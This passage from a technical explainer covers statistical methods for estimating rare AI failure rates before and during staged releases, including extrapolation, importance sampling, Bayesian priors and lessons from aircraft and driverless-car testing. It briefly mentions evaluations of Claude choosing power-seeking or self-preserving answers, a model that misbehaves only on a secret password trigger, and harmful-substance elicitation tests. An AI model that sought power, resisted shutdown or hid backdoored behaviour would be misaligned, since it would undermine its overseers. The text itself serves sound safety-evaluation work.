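The score rises with q. It is −2.63 for a probability of one in a million, −2.22 for one in 10,000 and 0.37 for one in two. If S is the share of queries that score above ψ, then for the highest scores ln S falls roughly in a straight line:

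ln S = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the sample. To find the score that only one query in n exceeds, they set S to 1/n, solve for ψ and convert the result back into a probability:

ψ_n = −(ln n + b)/a

q_n = exp(−exp(−ψ_n))

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually high or low values. For many distributions, the highest value in a large sample follows one of three patterns. In the Gumbel pattern, ln S falls in a straight line. Jones and colleagues give a rough argument for expecting this pattern here, but the main evidence for it is how well the forecasts work.

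For example, suppose a developer measures the elicitation probabilities of 1,000 queries. On the fitted line, one query in 100 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁴, which gives a = −5.68 and b = −19.5. The exponent has gone from −6 to −4, and on this line each further tenfold increase in the number of queries divides it by 1.5 again.

| One query in | Has an elicitation probability of at least |
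|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1 million (fitted) |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (fitted) |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 (forecast) |
| 1 million | 1 in 15 (forecast) |

If the line holds, averaging over all queries gives a failure rate of 1.3 per million, or about 6,600 failures a week after release in the running example. Sampling one answer to each of the same 1,000 queries would have had about a 1 in 760 chance of producing any failure. The forecast therefore gets far more information from the sample than counting failures could, but it depends heavily on the line, because more than 90% of the predicted failures come from queries rarer than one in 1,000, where the developer has hardly any data.

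### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a language model wrote 100,000 queries seeking harmful information. The team measured how likely two Claude models, and the base versions of each from before assistant training, were to respond with a particular harmful sentence or a keyword in it. They then divided the queries into small evaluation sets and larger sets that stood in for public use.

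Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of sizes, 72% of forecasts of the highest elicitation probability in the larger set were within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of 3,000 or more on average. The average absolute error was below two percentage points, so most of these errors concerned tiny probabilities.

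For a safety decision, a forecast that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten.

Particular sentences are only a stand-in for harmful answers in general, so the team also ran a smaller test in which they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku each of 10,000 queries at least 100 times and checked whether the answers contained a keyword for the substance. The forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average, but these failures were common enough to appear in a few hundred tries. In another test, the team gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 system prompts and forecast how likely it was to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Those forecasts were also fairly accurate, though a model's multiple-choice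 answers may differ from what it does as an agent.

All of these tests extrapolated by a factor of 1,000 at most, because checking a longer forecast would have required too many queries. In the running example, one week of public use contains 2,500 times as many queries as the whole trial, and a year contains 130,000 times as many. The evaluation queries also came from the same source as the queries used to check the forecasts. Jones and colleagues suggest that developers could take evaluation queries from past use or a small beta test. The queries from a limited release can therefore be valuable even if every answer to them was harmless. But Jones and colleagues also warn that attackers may adapt to a new model and that users may apply it in new settings.

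### Why forecasts come out too high or too low

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, identified the sources of this method's errors. One source is chance variation in the sample. The forecast treats the highest of 1,000 scores as the level that one query in 1,001 exceeds. That is the average share of queries above the highest score, but the line is fitted to the logarithm of the share, and the average logarithm corresponds to about one in 1,800. The line therefore tends to climb too steeply, which makes the forecast too high. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, an earlier version of the analysis, describes this as an error in the safer direction.

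The true tail may also curve. If the scores level off among rarer queries, the forecast will be too high, and if they rise faster than the line, it will be too low. A third error arises when public use includes a rare type of query that the sample lacks. Suppose that in the example above, the model fails half the time on a type of query that makes up one in 50,000. A sample of 1,000 has a 98% chance of containing none. In that case, the forecast would still be 1.3 failures per million, but the true rate would be 11.3 per million, or more than 56,000 failures a week instead of 6,600.

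This seems to matter with real users. Schwarzer and Niekum took WildChat prompts with a toxicity label and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one case, which they chose to illustrate a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the result for 2,050 others, and the forecast was about 60 times too low. The queries about dangerous substances were probably more alike, because one model wrote all the queries for a given substance from the same instructions. The 34% share of underestimates may therefore be too low for a mixed group of users.

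Schwarzer and Niekum argue that better forecasting can't solve this if a model's scores on common queries reveal little about its scores on rare ones. They propose training the model so that its highest scores in a small sample predict those in a large one. In two artificial tests, a password game and a simulated maze with traps, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. On the toxic prompts, the median reduction was about threefold for the one small model whose results they show. The training needs a large and varied set of inputs, so it presumably can't help with types of query that are also missing from that set.

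A developer can test the forecast on data from the trial. In the running example, the developer could fit the line to 2,000 of the cohort's queries and compare its forecast with the scores of all 2 million. If the forecast failed, there would be little reason to trust an extrapolation to the public, which is a further 2,500-fold step. That step would remain untested even if the forecast succeeded.

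### Sampling where failures are common

Instead of extrapolating to rare failures, a developer can make them common in the test and then correct for having done so. This is *importance sampling*. Each test case gets a weight:

w = (probability of the case in real use) / (probability of the case in the test)

The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failures, divided by the number of test cases. The developer in the running example used a simple form of this method by recruiting 2,000 people from an at-risk group and then scaling their failures down to the group's share of the public.

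Suppose one query in 10,000 asks an agent to clean up a shared folder, and the agent deletes the wrong files in one such case out of 100. If it never does so elsewhere, the overall failure rate is one in a million. The developer now builds a test of 2,000 queries, half of them about shared folders and half drawn from everything else. Folder queries make up 50% of the test but only 0.01% of real use, so each has a weight of 0.0002. The 1,000 folder queries should produce about ten failures, and the estimate is

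10 × 0.0002 / 2,000 = 1 in a million

Getting ten failures from ordinary traffic would take 10 million queries on average, 5,000 times as many.

The result is much less reliable if failures also occur where the developer seldom tests. Suppose the agent also deletes the wrong files in ten out of a million ordinary queries, so that the true rate is 11 per million. The 1,000 ordinary queries in the test have only a 1% chance of including such a failure. In the other 99% of tests, the estimate will be about one per million, one eleventh of the true rate. In the remaining 1%, a single ordinary failure has a weight of about 2 and adds 1,000 per million to the estimate, making it about 90 times the true rate. The estimates would average out to the correct rate over many tests, but the developer will run only one, and the ten folder failures expected in that test would make its estimate look precise.

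If the test left out all ordinary queries, even the average would be wrong. Every case that can fail in real use must have some chance of entering the test. A common safeguard is to draw part of the test from real use, which limits the size of the weights. If a tenth of the cases come from real use, no weight can exceed ten.

### Two tests of importance sampling

Angell and colleagues keep the request fixed and draw answers from an altered copy of the model that is more likely to respond harmfully. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. This gave about the same rates as direct counting, with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. For example, 500 answers were enough to estimate a harm rate of around one in 10,000. The method also worked for sycophancy and invented facts on small sets of leading questions.

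Their check becomes weak at the low end of this range. The direct counts used 10,000 answers per request, so a rate of one in 10,000 would produce one harmful answer on average. A count of one is consistent, at 95% confidence, with any rate between about one in 395,000 and one in 1,800. The comparison also left out requests with a direct count of zero. Yet the paper reports much lower estimates, including a harm rate of five in a trillion for the model Phi-4 on a request about demeaning someone because of their gender. Checking that figure directly would take hundreds of billions of answers.

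Even a correct estimate for one request may be a poor guide to similar ones. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request in 25 ways without trying to bypass the safeguards. In the Phi-4 example, one rewording raised the estimated harm rate to 1.5 in 1,000, about 300 million times the estimate for the original wording. With Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate for the original wording was zero, but the most harmful rewording had a rate of 14%. A developer therefore needs estimates for many wordings. They found that estimates from 30% of the reworded requests predicted the highest risks among the other 70% well. But they split the rewordings at random, so both parts contained versions of the same requests. Predicting the risks of entirely new requests would probably be harder.

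In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) varied the queries using templates. "Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000. They replaced the names and numbers in school maths problems to produce about 100,000 versions of each. A model answered each version several times, and failed if its most common answer was wrong. The failures were spread very unevenly. On one template, 82% of a small OpenAI model's failures came from problems in which two sevenths of the golf balls were blue.

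The procedure starts with random versions of a problem and notes which names and numbers occur in the failures. It then draws those names and numbers more often, repeats the process and finally reweights the results. For one model and template, this required 156 times fewer answers than random testing for the same precision. Other reductions were much smaller. On another template, they ranged from under fourfold to about sixteenfold, depending on how many answers went into each vote. The number of answers matters because voting removes random slips and leaves more concentrated failures.

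Despite the title, the measured failure rates were mostly between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and template with too few failures for a reliable estimate. The search also needs at least one failure in an early round to guide later sampling. Every version of a problem in these tests had a known probability, while a developer has to estimate from logs how often the public will send each kind of query.

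### Estimates without a known trigger

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2025) studied a more basic form of the problem, which they call *low-probability estimation*. The task is to estimate the probability of a specified output, given an exact input distribution, when that probability is too small to measure by ordinary sampling. They used very small language models, with one to four layers, and estimated the probability that a particular token would be the model's most likely next token.

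The small scale let Wu and Hilton run 4.3 billion random inputs through each model and select tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They then tested how well each method estimated these probabilities using only about 65,000 model runs. Importance sampling did best, but it has to find inputs that trigger the event, and it will probably fail if nobody can find any. For example, a model that misbehaves only when its input contains a certain long password could have a failure rate above zero that no search would reveal.

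Wu and Hilton therefore also tried to estimate the probability from the model's internal calculations, without finding a trigger. One of their methods splits the numbers that determine the next token into two parts, treats the parts as independent, and pairs every first part with every second part. The 65,000 runs yield about 4 billion artificial combinations, and the method counts how many would produce the event. It did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* explains why such methods are of interest. The space of possible inputs may be too large to search thoroughly, so a developer who relies on finding triggers can't be confident that none remain.

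### Extrapolating from a less safe model

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, October 2026) combines sampling from an altered model with extrapolation. The method starts from two versions of a model, from before and after training that made a failure rarer. It reverses the effect of that training on the model's probabilities until the failure is common enough to count. It then uses the probabilities of the collected failures to estimate how quickly the rate falls as the model moves back towards its safer form, and extends that trend to the safer model. An earlier paper, *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* (Pernice and Aranguri), used a similar idea but measured the rate at several points along the way.

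Of ALE's 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct counts, for failure rates down to about one in 100,000. Each set of estimates used about 1,000 labelled answers and a larger number of unlabelled ones. All the tests used one model, Qwen3-8B, and short pieces of code, such as an insecure comparison of two secret tokens.

Importance sampling also produced large errors in the same study. In some tasks, the altered model seldom wrote the kinds of faulty code that accounted for most of the original model's failures. One reweighted estimate was about 75 times too low, and another was 11 times too high because it rested on a single failure with a large weight. ALE avoided these two errors but made others, including one estimate eight times too low and another five times too high. Reichherzer and colleagues recommend calculating both estimates from the same answers as a cross-check,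 because the two methods depend on different assumptions.

### Chains of likelier steps

A rare event can also be the last in a chain of less rare ones. If event F happens only when F_1, F_2 and so on have happened, its probability is a product:

P(F) = P(F_1) × P(F_2 given F_1) × P(F_3 given F_2) × …

A one-in-a-million event might consist of six steps, each with a probability of one in ten. *Multilevel splitting* and the closely related *subset simulation* estimate the probability of each step in turn. After the first round, the tester keeps the tenth of cases that came closest to failing, makes small changes to them to produce a full set of new cases that are at least as bad, and repeats the process. With 1,000 independent cases at each step, 6,000 cases would give an estimate with a standard error of about 23%. Direct counting would need more than 18 million cases for the same precision.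 In practice, the new cases resemble the ones they came from, so the method saves fewer cases than this.

The tester needs a way to measure how close a harmless answer came to failure, which is easy if the failure is a matter of degree. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used subset simulation to study extremely long answers, which waste computing power. Length provides a natural scale, because a tester can look first for answers above 1,000 tokens, then above 2,000, and so on. Their method, RARETRAP, needs no access to a model's internal workings. They applied it to ten open models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 queries.

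But the method generates its queries as artificial strings of tokens from random numbers, and the estimated probability depends on how it generates them. Eshra and colleagues say their figures should be used to compare models, not to estimate how common the behaviour is in public use. The method would also struggle with a failure that has no intermediate stages. If a model reveals a password only in response to one strange phrase, similar phrases may look no different from the rest.

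For agents, the steps can be milestones in a dangerous task, and testers may start the agent from a prepared state before each one. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculate what testers can conclude if the agent fails every time. Suppose a task has four milestones and the agent fails all ten attempts at each. If every failure in real use sends the agent back to the start, the tester can be 97.5% confident that the agent's chance of completing the task within 185 attempts is at most 1%, where an attempt is one try at one milestone. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same test results support that claim for only ten attempts. Both conclusions assume that the agent is no more likely to pass a milestone in real use than from the prepared state, which the test itself can't confirm.

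### What a developer must know beforehand

All these methods save queries by using knowledge that a simple count does not require.

| Method | Definition of the failure | Queries | How the developer recognises it | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting in a live trial | May come afterwards | Ordinary use | Review or user reports | None beyond ordinary use |
| Forecast from the ten highest scores | Particular words or a type of answer | Random sample of the use in question | Exact wording, or a grader for repeated answers | Token probabilities, or many repeated answers |
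| Reweighting answers | A type of answer | Fixed requests | Grader | Model weights |
| Reweighting queries | A wrong answer | Known probability for every query | Answer key | Ordinary answers |
| Low-probability estimation | One particular token | Exact mathematical description | The token itself | Internal calculations |
| ALE | A specified fault | Fixed prompts | Automatic test | Token probabilities of two versions |
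| RARETRAP | A level of severity | Artificial prompts | Automatic measure of severity | Ordinary answers |

A live trial, the first row of the table, is the least efficient method, but it is the only one in which someone may notice a failure that nobody had thought of. For example, nobody could have written a grader for calculator hacking, or chosen a sentence to look for, until someone had noticed it. A forecast of almost no dangerous chemistry sets no upper bound on how often the model deletes files.

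The sample also gives no elicitation probability for a query that nobody in the cohort sends, such as the one about the two patients' files. Importance sampling can't weight such a query correctly unless the developer knows that it exists and roughly how common it will be.

These estimates also include harmless answers that the grader wrongly flags. If it wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless answers, an estimate of one in a billion may mean that the altered model rarely produced those answers.

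Nobody has shown that the lowest estimates for large models are right. To see about ten failures at a rate of one in a billion, a tester needs about 10 billion labelled answers. Wu and Hilton could approach that scale because their models were tiny and the event was a single token, but even they would have seen the rarest events only about four times. The other studies that compared their estimates with direct counts had to choose failures common enough to count. This may make the methods look more accurate than they are for rarer failures, because a failure of one in 10,000 may be the extreme end of an ordinary weakness, while a failure of one in a billion may depend on an unusual trigger that follows no trend.

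A high estimate is therefore more useful than a low one. If one query in a million is forecast to fail once in 15 tries, the developer has good reason to search for such queries before the release, and finding one would confirm the danger. A forecast of one failure in a billion can't replace the upper bound of 1.5 per million from a trial with no failures, because a single missing type of query could make the true rate a thousand times higher.

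## What a failure-free stage says about the next, larger stage

After a trial with no failures, a developer must decide how many people get the model next. The upper bound of 1.5 per million gives a worst case to plan for, but not the probability that the next stage will also be free of failures. To calculate that probability, the developer needs a *prior*, a distribution that describes how plausible each failure rate was before the trial.

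The simplest choice is the uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. Averaging the chance of n harmless exposures over all these rates gives

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 1)

In the same way, the chance that n + N exposures are all harmless is 1/(n + N + 1). Dividing the second result by the first gives the chance that N further exposures are clean after n clean ones:

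(n + 1)/(n + N + 1)

In the running example, the first 2 million queries produced no failures. The chance that the next stage also has none is one half if it is the same size and 9% if it is ten times larger. For the first week of full release, with 5 billion queries, the chance is 0.04%.

### How much rests on the prior

The uniform prior puts half its weight on failure rates above one in two and only a millionth on rates below one in a million, which nobody believes about a model that has passed internal tests. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives more weight to rates near 0 and 1. It makes the chance of N further clean exposures about √(n/(n + N)). A developer could also give equal weight to six rates from one in 10,000 to one in a billion, each a tenth of the one before.

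Some developers may believe that a particular failure cannot occur at all. If that belief has probability π and the rest of the prior is uniform, the chance becomes

[π + (1 − π)/(n + N + 1)] / [π + (1 − π)/(n + 1)]

| Prior | Next 2 million queries clean | Next 20 million | First week of full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 50% | 9% | 0.04% |
| Jeffreys | 71% | 30% | 2% |
| Equal weight on six rates | 90% | 65% | 0.2% |
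| One-in-a-million chance that the failure cannot occur, otherwise uniform | 83% | 70% | 67% |
| 10% chance that it cannot occur, otherwise uniform | Over 99.999% | Over 99.999% | Over 99.999% |

The same clean trial thus supports anything from near-certain failure in the first week to near-certain safety. The last two rows look absurd because of the uniform part of the prior. Nearly all the rates it contains would have produced failures within 2 million queries, so a clean trial leaves most of the probability on "cannot occur". The alternative worth taking seriously is a rate such as one in a billion, but a uniform prior gives such rates almost no weight.

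### Why testing alone cannot establish very low rates

Engineers who build aircraft controls faced this problem long before AI developers did. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) derived the same prediction for software that runs continuously. After t₀ hours without a failure, an observer with no prior knowledge should put the chance of another t failure-free hours at t₀/(t₀ + t). The software therefore has an even chance of running for another t₀ hours without failing. For an even chance of a billion more failure-free hours, the observer must already have seen a billion, which would take about 114,000 years.

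Such requirements exist because small failure rates add up over a fleet. Civil aircraft are required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. At that rate, 1,000 aircraft in service for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

An observer who starts with strong beliefs needs less testing, but the conclusion then depends mostly on those beliefs. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the software must have a median time to failure of a million hours, and the tester has time for only a thousand hours of testing. The tester must be nearly convinced before testing that the software meets the requirement. A good record with earlier products doesn't justify that much confidence. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer began with no opinion of it, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n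 + 2). After nine safe products in a row, that chance is 91%, and even that assumes the tenth resembles the others.

Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. One copy would run for 1.14 million years on average before it failed. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

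They also examined whether repairs could shorten the process. Using data from six programs, they extrapolated how the failure rate fell with each repaired bug, and estimated that testers would wait between 45,000 and 680,000 years for the last bug they had to remove. Littlewood and Strigini show similar diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system, where almost twelve times as much testing raised the estimated time between failures less than fourfold. Testers find the bugs that cause frequent failures first, so later bugs take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less.

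Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive few inputs and can be tested much faster than they operate. Language models partly fit this exception, because a developer can run many copies at once and replay 3 billion queries without waiting for users to send them. But a tester has to check whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. So the limits on testing a chatbot are likely to be the grader's accuracy and how realistic the queries are.

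### RAND's 275 million miles

The best-known calculation of this kind concerns driverless cars. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, concluded that companies would need hundreds of millions of test miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their cars' reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. The most quoted figure is 275 million miles without a fatality. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, it comes from a binomial model with a 95% confidence level and a benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The rule of three gives the same figure, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million. Strigini (2021) equates this to 100 cars driving nonstop for 12.5 years at 25 miles an hour.

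The calculation assumes that every mile carries the same risk, that miles are independent and that the car does not change. The benchmark is an average over all human drivers, including drunk and reckless ones, so a car that passes has only met a modest standard. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles. In a RAND statement quoted by Fortune (2016), Paddock said that even 10 million would not support statistical conclusions about safety. This is true for deaths, since a car as dangerous as the average driver would have a 90% chance of covering 10 million miles without a fatality, and one ten times as dangerous would still have a 34% chance.

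### The least favourable prior

A classical calculation like RAND's leaves out whatever engineers knew before the test. An ordinary Bayesian one needs a complete prior, most of which engineers would have to invent. With *conservative Bayesian inference*, which Salako and Zhao used for correlated tests, engineers state only beliefs they can defend, then calculate the result from the least favourable prior that fits those beliefs.

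Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, applied it to RAND's problem. The assessor states a probability θ that the car already meets an ambitious goal ε, here a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers. The claim to be proved is a weaker one, that the rate is below the human rate p. The least favourable prior puts the probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p, where the claim is false but the car looks as good as a failing car can. Each clean mile then shifts the odds only slightly, and the number of clean miles needed for 95% confidence is

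n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε)

where 19 is the odds that correspond to 95%. With θ at 90%, this gives 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure. With θ at 10%, it gives 476 million.

The same formula applies to the running example if the developer's goal is one failure in 100 million queries and the claim is a rate below one in a million. A developer who is 90% sure before the trial of having met the goal needs 755,000 clean queries, one who is 50% sure needs about 3 million, and one who is 10% sure needs 5.2 million. The four-week trial is long enough only for the first. A developer who was already 95% sure would need no trial at all, so the support for the claim depends heavily on the basis for that initial confidence.

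Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, suggest starting from the share of similar systems, verified in similar ways, that turned out to be free of safety faults. Few such statistics exist for language models. Under these beliefs, no amount of testing can support a claim stricter than ε, because the assessor gave no reason to think the failure rate might be lower.

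The method is conservative only about the prior. It can't correct a bad log. Salako and Muhammad found that records which count failures without distinguishing their types can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. The worst prior for one question may also be too optimistic for another, so the developer has to repeat the calculation for each decision.

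### The argument for gradual expansion

Testing that can't prove a system safe for its whole life may still justify the next stage of its use. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) make this case for driverless vehicles in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*. They ask whether the next period will pass without an accident, which is closer to what a regulator or company has to decide than whether the failure rate is low enough.

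In the basic version, the assessor states only a probability P that the system cannot fail through its design. If it can fail, at some rate q, the chance that the next N exposures are clean after n clean ones is

[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(n+N)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^n]

The method uses the q that makes this chance smallest. A high rate would already have caused failures, and a very low one would cause none in the next stage, so the worst rate lies in between. For a tenfold larger stage in the running example, with P at 90%, the worst rate is about one in 8 million. A fault that rare has a 78% chance of causing no failures in the trial, but only an 8% chance of causing none in the next 20 million queries.

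| Belief that the failure cannot occur | Next 2 million queries clean, at worst | Next 20 million | First week of full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48% | 16% | 10% |
| 50% | 83% | 60% | 50% |
| 90% | 97% | 93% | 90% |

The 10% belief led to near-certainty with a uniform prior for the remaining 90%, but here it leads to a 10% chance of a clean first week. In the last column, the trial raises 90% only to 90.03%, because 2 million queries provide very little evidence about 5 billion. A trial provides much more evidence about a stage of similar size. Bishop and colleagues calculate that an assessor who wants 95% confidence in the next stage needs a prior belief of 93% if that stage is ten times as large as all previous use, 82% if it is equally large and 50% if it is a fifth as large.

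They illustrate gradual expansion with a car that its assessor is 80% sure will never have an accident, where a 10% risk of an accident per stage is acceptable. Each stage may then contain up to three times as much driving as all earlier stages together. For example, one car could drive for the first month, three for the second and nine for the third. If the 80% belief is justified, the total chance of an accident is at most 20%, however many stages there are.

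A growing fleet uses up its allowed driving in less calendar time than a fleet of constant size. If the evidence from one stage justifies five times as much driving in the next, a fleet of constant size can run the next stage for five times as long as the first. A fleet that has added vehicles at a constant rate from the start, and continues to do so, reaches the limit after only 1.45 times as long.

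The weak point of the argument is P, the probability that the system cannot fail. Bishop and colleagues consider a high value plausible for a truck in a mine or a driverless metro train with a simple, thoroughly checked safety monitor. They don't expect it for a car that relies on machine learning in ordinary traffic. For complex systems, the assessor can replace "cannot fail" with "fails at a negligible rate", but at scale that rate must be extremely low. In the running example, it would have to be around one in a trillion to give only 0.005 expected failures in the first week.

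A language model's trained refusals hardly justify such a belief, because many models in Angell and colleagues' tests eventually answered requests they had first refused. Some limits outside the model might justify it. For example, an agent whose account has no permission to delete files can't delete them whatever it writes, and a developer may reasonably be 90% sure that the permission check works.

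The abstract of a talk, *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), argues that using accident-free testing to justify more testing exposes other road users to undue risk, and that phased releases of software updates have the same problem. It proposes basing each expansion on the *safety case*, the documented argument for why the system is safe, rather than on miles driven. This objection is strong against a developer who has no good reason for confidence at the start and hopes a clean first stage will provide one. It has less force if P rests on real engineering evidence. However, *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as reminders that assessments made before operation can be badly wrong.

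### A ladder of tenfold stages

Suppose the developer in the running example multiplies the number of users by ten every four weeks, as long as no failure appears. Under a uniform prior, each new stage has only about a 9% or 10% chance of being failure-free, because it is at least nine times as large as all the earlier stages combined. For most failures, then, the purpose of expanding in stages is to find them while few people are using the model.

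How many failures occur before the developer halts a stage depends on the failure rate p, the number of exposures per week u, and the delay D, in weeks, between the first recognised failure and the halt. If the developer recognises a share s of failures, it takes 1/s failures on average to get the first recognised one. More follow during the delay, so the expected total is

1/s + p·u·D

The table below uses a failure rate of one in a million and assumes that the developer recognises every failure eventually.

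| Users | Queries in four weeks | Failures before a halt, one-day delay | One-week delay | Upper bound if this and all earlier stages are clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2 million | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1 in 667,000 |
| 100,000 | 20 million | 1.7 | 6 | 1 in 7.3 million |
| 1 million | 200 million | 8 | 51 | 1 in 74 million |
| 10 million | 2 billion | 72 | 501 | 1 in 741 million |
| 100 million | 20 billion | 715 | 5,001 | 1 in 7.4 billion |

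Withdrawing a faulty update can take several days. OpenAI took about five days from the start of its sycophantic GPT-4o update to the end of the rollback, even though that fault was common. A fault with a rate of one in a million would occur about 3,600 times in five days of full release.

The intermediate stages matter most for faults that the first trial is likely to miss. If the failure rate is one in 10 million and the halt is delayed by one week, going straight from 10,000 users to 100 million leads to about 410 failures on average before the halt. This is because the trial has an 82% chance of revealing no failures, and full release then produces 500 a week. With the intermediate stages, the average is about two, but full release comes at least twelve weeks later.

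These figures hold only if the developer waits for late reports before each expansion. If failures take two weeks to recognise and the developer expands on the last day of a four-week stage, nobody has had time to notice failures from the second half. Only 1 million of the 2 million queries then count as failure-free, and the upper bound is 3 per million instead of 1.5. If a harm takes four months to recognise, a developer using four-week stages would reach the entire public before the first warning.

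### The first failure

The expected number of failures before a halt is at least one, however small the stages. That is tolerable if the failure is a deleted file with a backup, since a staged release reduces hundreds of restorations to a handful. But if a single failure is catastrophic, such as giving usable instructions for a pathogen to someone who intends to make it, halting afterwards is too late. Staging changes when the first such failure occurs and which user triggers it, but doesn't by itself make that failure less likely over the model's life.

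A staged release can prevent the first irreversible harm only if a less serious event comes first as a warning. Suppose a filter blocks 99 of every 100 dangerous answers and records each one it blocks. If the developer halts at the first blocked answer, there is still a 1% chance that the first dangerous answer got through. A slow response adds to this risk, because each further dangerous answer during the delay has its own 1% chance of getting through. The warning also has to come from the same weakness as the harm. For example, the developer learns nothing from blocked answers in English about requests in a language the filter can't read.

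### Checking again and again

A developer who stops the trial at the first failure can check the logs as often as they like without weakening the result. A model with failure rate p has the same chance, (1 − p)^n, of getting through n exposures without a failure, however often they check. Repeated checking does weaken the result if the developer tolerates some failures and continues the trial until the observed failure rate looks good.

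For example, suppose the developer will approve a model as soon as the 95% upper bound on its failure rate falls to two per million queries. The model would qualify after 1.5 million queries with no failures, 2.4 million with one, 3.1 million with two or 3.9 million with three. A model with a true rate of exactly two per million has a 5% chance of meeting any given one of these conditions when the developer checks it, but about an 11% chance of meeting at least one of the four.

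*Sequential tests*, such as the betting method of Li and colleagues, avoid this problem. In the classic version, developed by the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1940s, the tester compares two possible failure rates and keeps a running score of how much better the higher rate fits the data than the lower one. Each failure raises the score, each harmless exposure lowers it slightly, and the test ends when the score crosses an upper or lower limit. The limits depend on how often the tester is willing to be wrong.

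Suppose the old model fails once per million queries and the developer wants to test whether the new one fails four times as often, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and 80% power. With a sequential test, the developer can accept the new model after 519,000 queries without a failure, and each failure postpones acceptance by another 462,000 queries. Three failures within the first 462,000 queries, or four within the first 924,000, raise the alarm. On average the test ends before a million queries, while a fixed-length test needs about 2 million. The running example's cohort could finish the sequential test in about two weeks, but this test only checks for a fourfold increase. It can't speed up the search for failures too rare to appear in the cohort.

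Repeated attempts at release create a similar problem. Suppose a model fails once per million queries, and after each trial with a failure the developer makes a change that has no effect and starts another four-week trial. Each trial has a 13.5% chance of being failure-free, so the chance that at least one of five is failure-free is 52%. If the developer stops at that trial and reports only its result, the fault will seem to have been fixed.

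### When the model changes

The formulas also assume that the next stage uses the same system as the last. Developers often use a limited release to find things to change, and a new model version, a reworded system prompt or a stricter filter can each alter the failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair may introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse the system could then become. They think developers can gain confidence in a repair only by running the software for a long time without the repair causing a failure.

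Bishop and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful. If the developer can show that a change did not make the system less safe, all the earlier clean exposures still count as conservative evidence about the new version, but this is difficult to show. Suppose the developer is 97% sure that a new system prompt did not reduce safety, and starts from the uniform prior, under which the rule of three also gives a 95% Bayesian bound. The 3% doubt raises the bound from 1.5 to 1.9 per million. If the developer is only 95% sure, the old trial can no longer support any useful bound at 95% confidence, because the doubt about the change already equals the 5% allowed for error.

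Even a stricter filter may deserve such doubt, because it could make the model reword its answers in ways the monitoring misses, or lead users to rephrase their requests until one gets through. A small edit with a narrow effect may need only a replay and a short stage at the current size. After retraining, it seems safer to return to the first stage and treat the old record as encouraging, but not count it as failure-free exposures.

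### Choosing the size of the next stage

A developer can turn all this into a rule by deciding in advance how many failures would be tolerable. For a recoverable harm, the limit applies to failures before a halt. Call it H, and use the upper bound 3/n as the failure rate. The largest acceptable number of exposures per week is then

u = (H − 1/s) × n / (3D)

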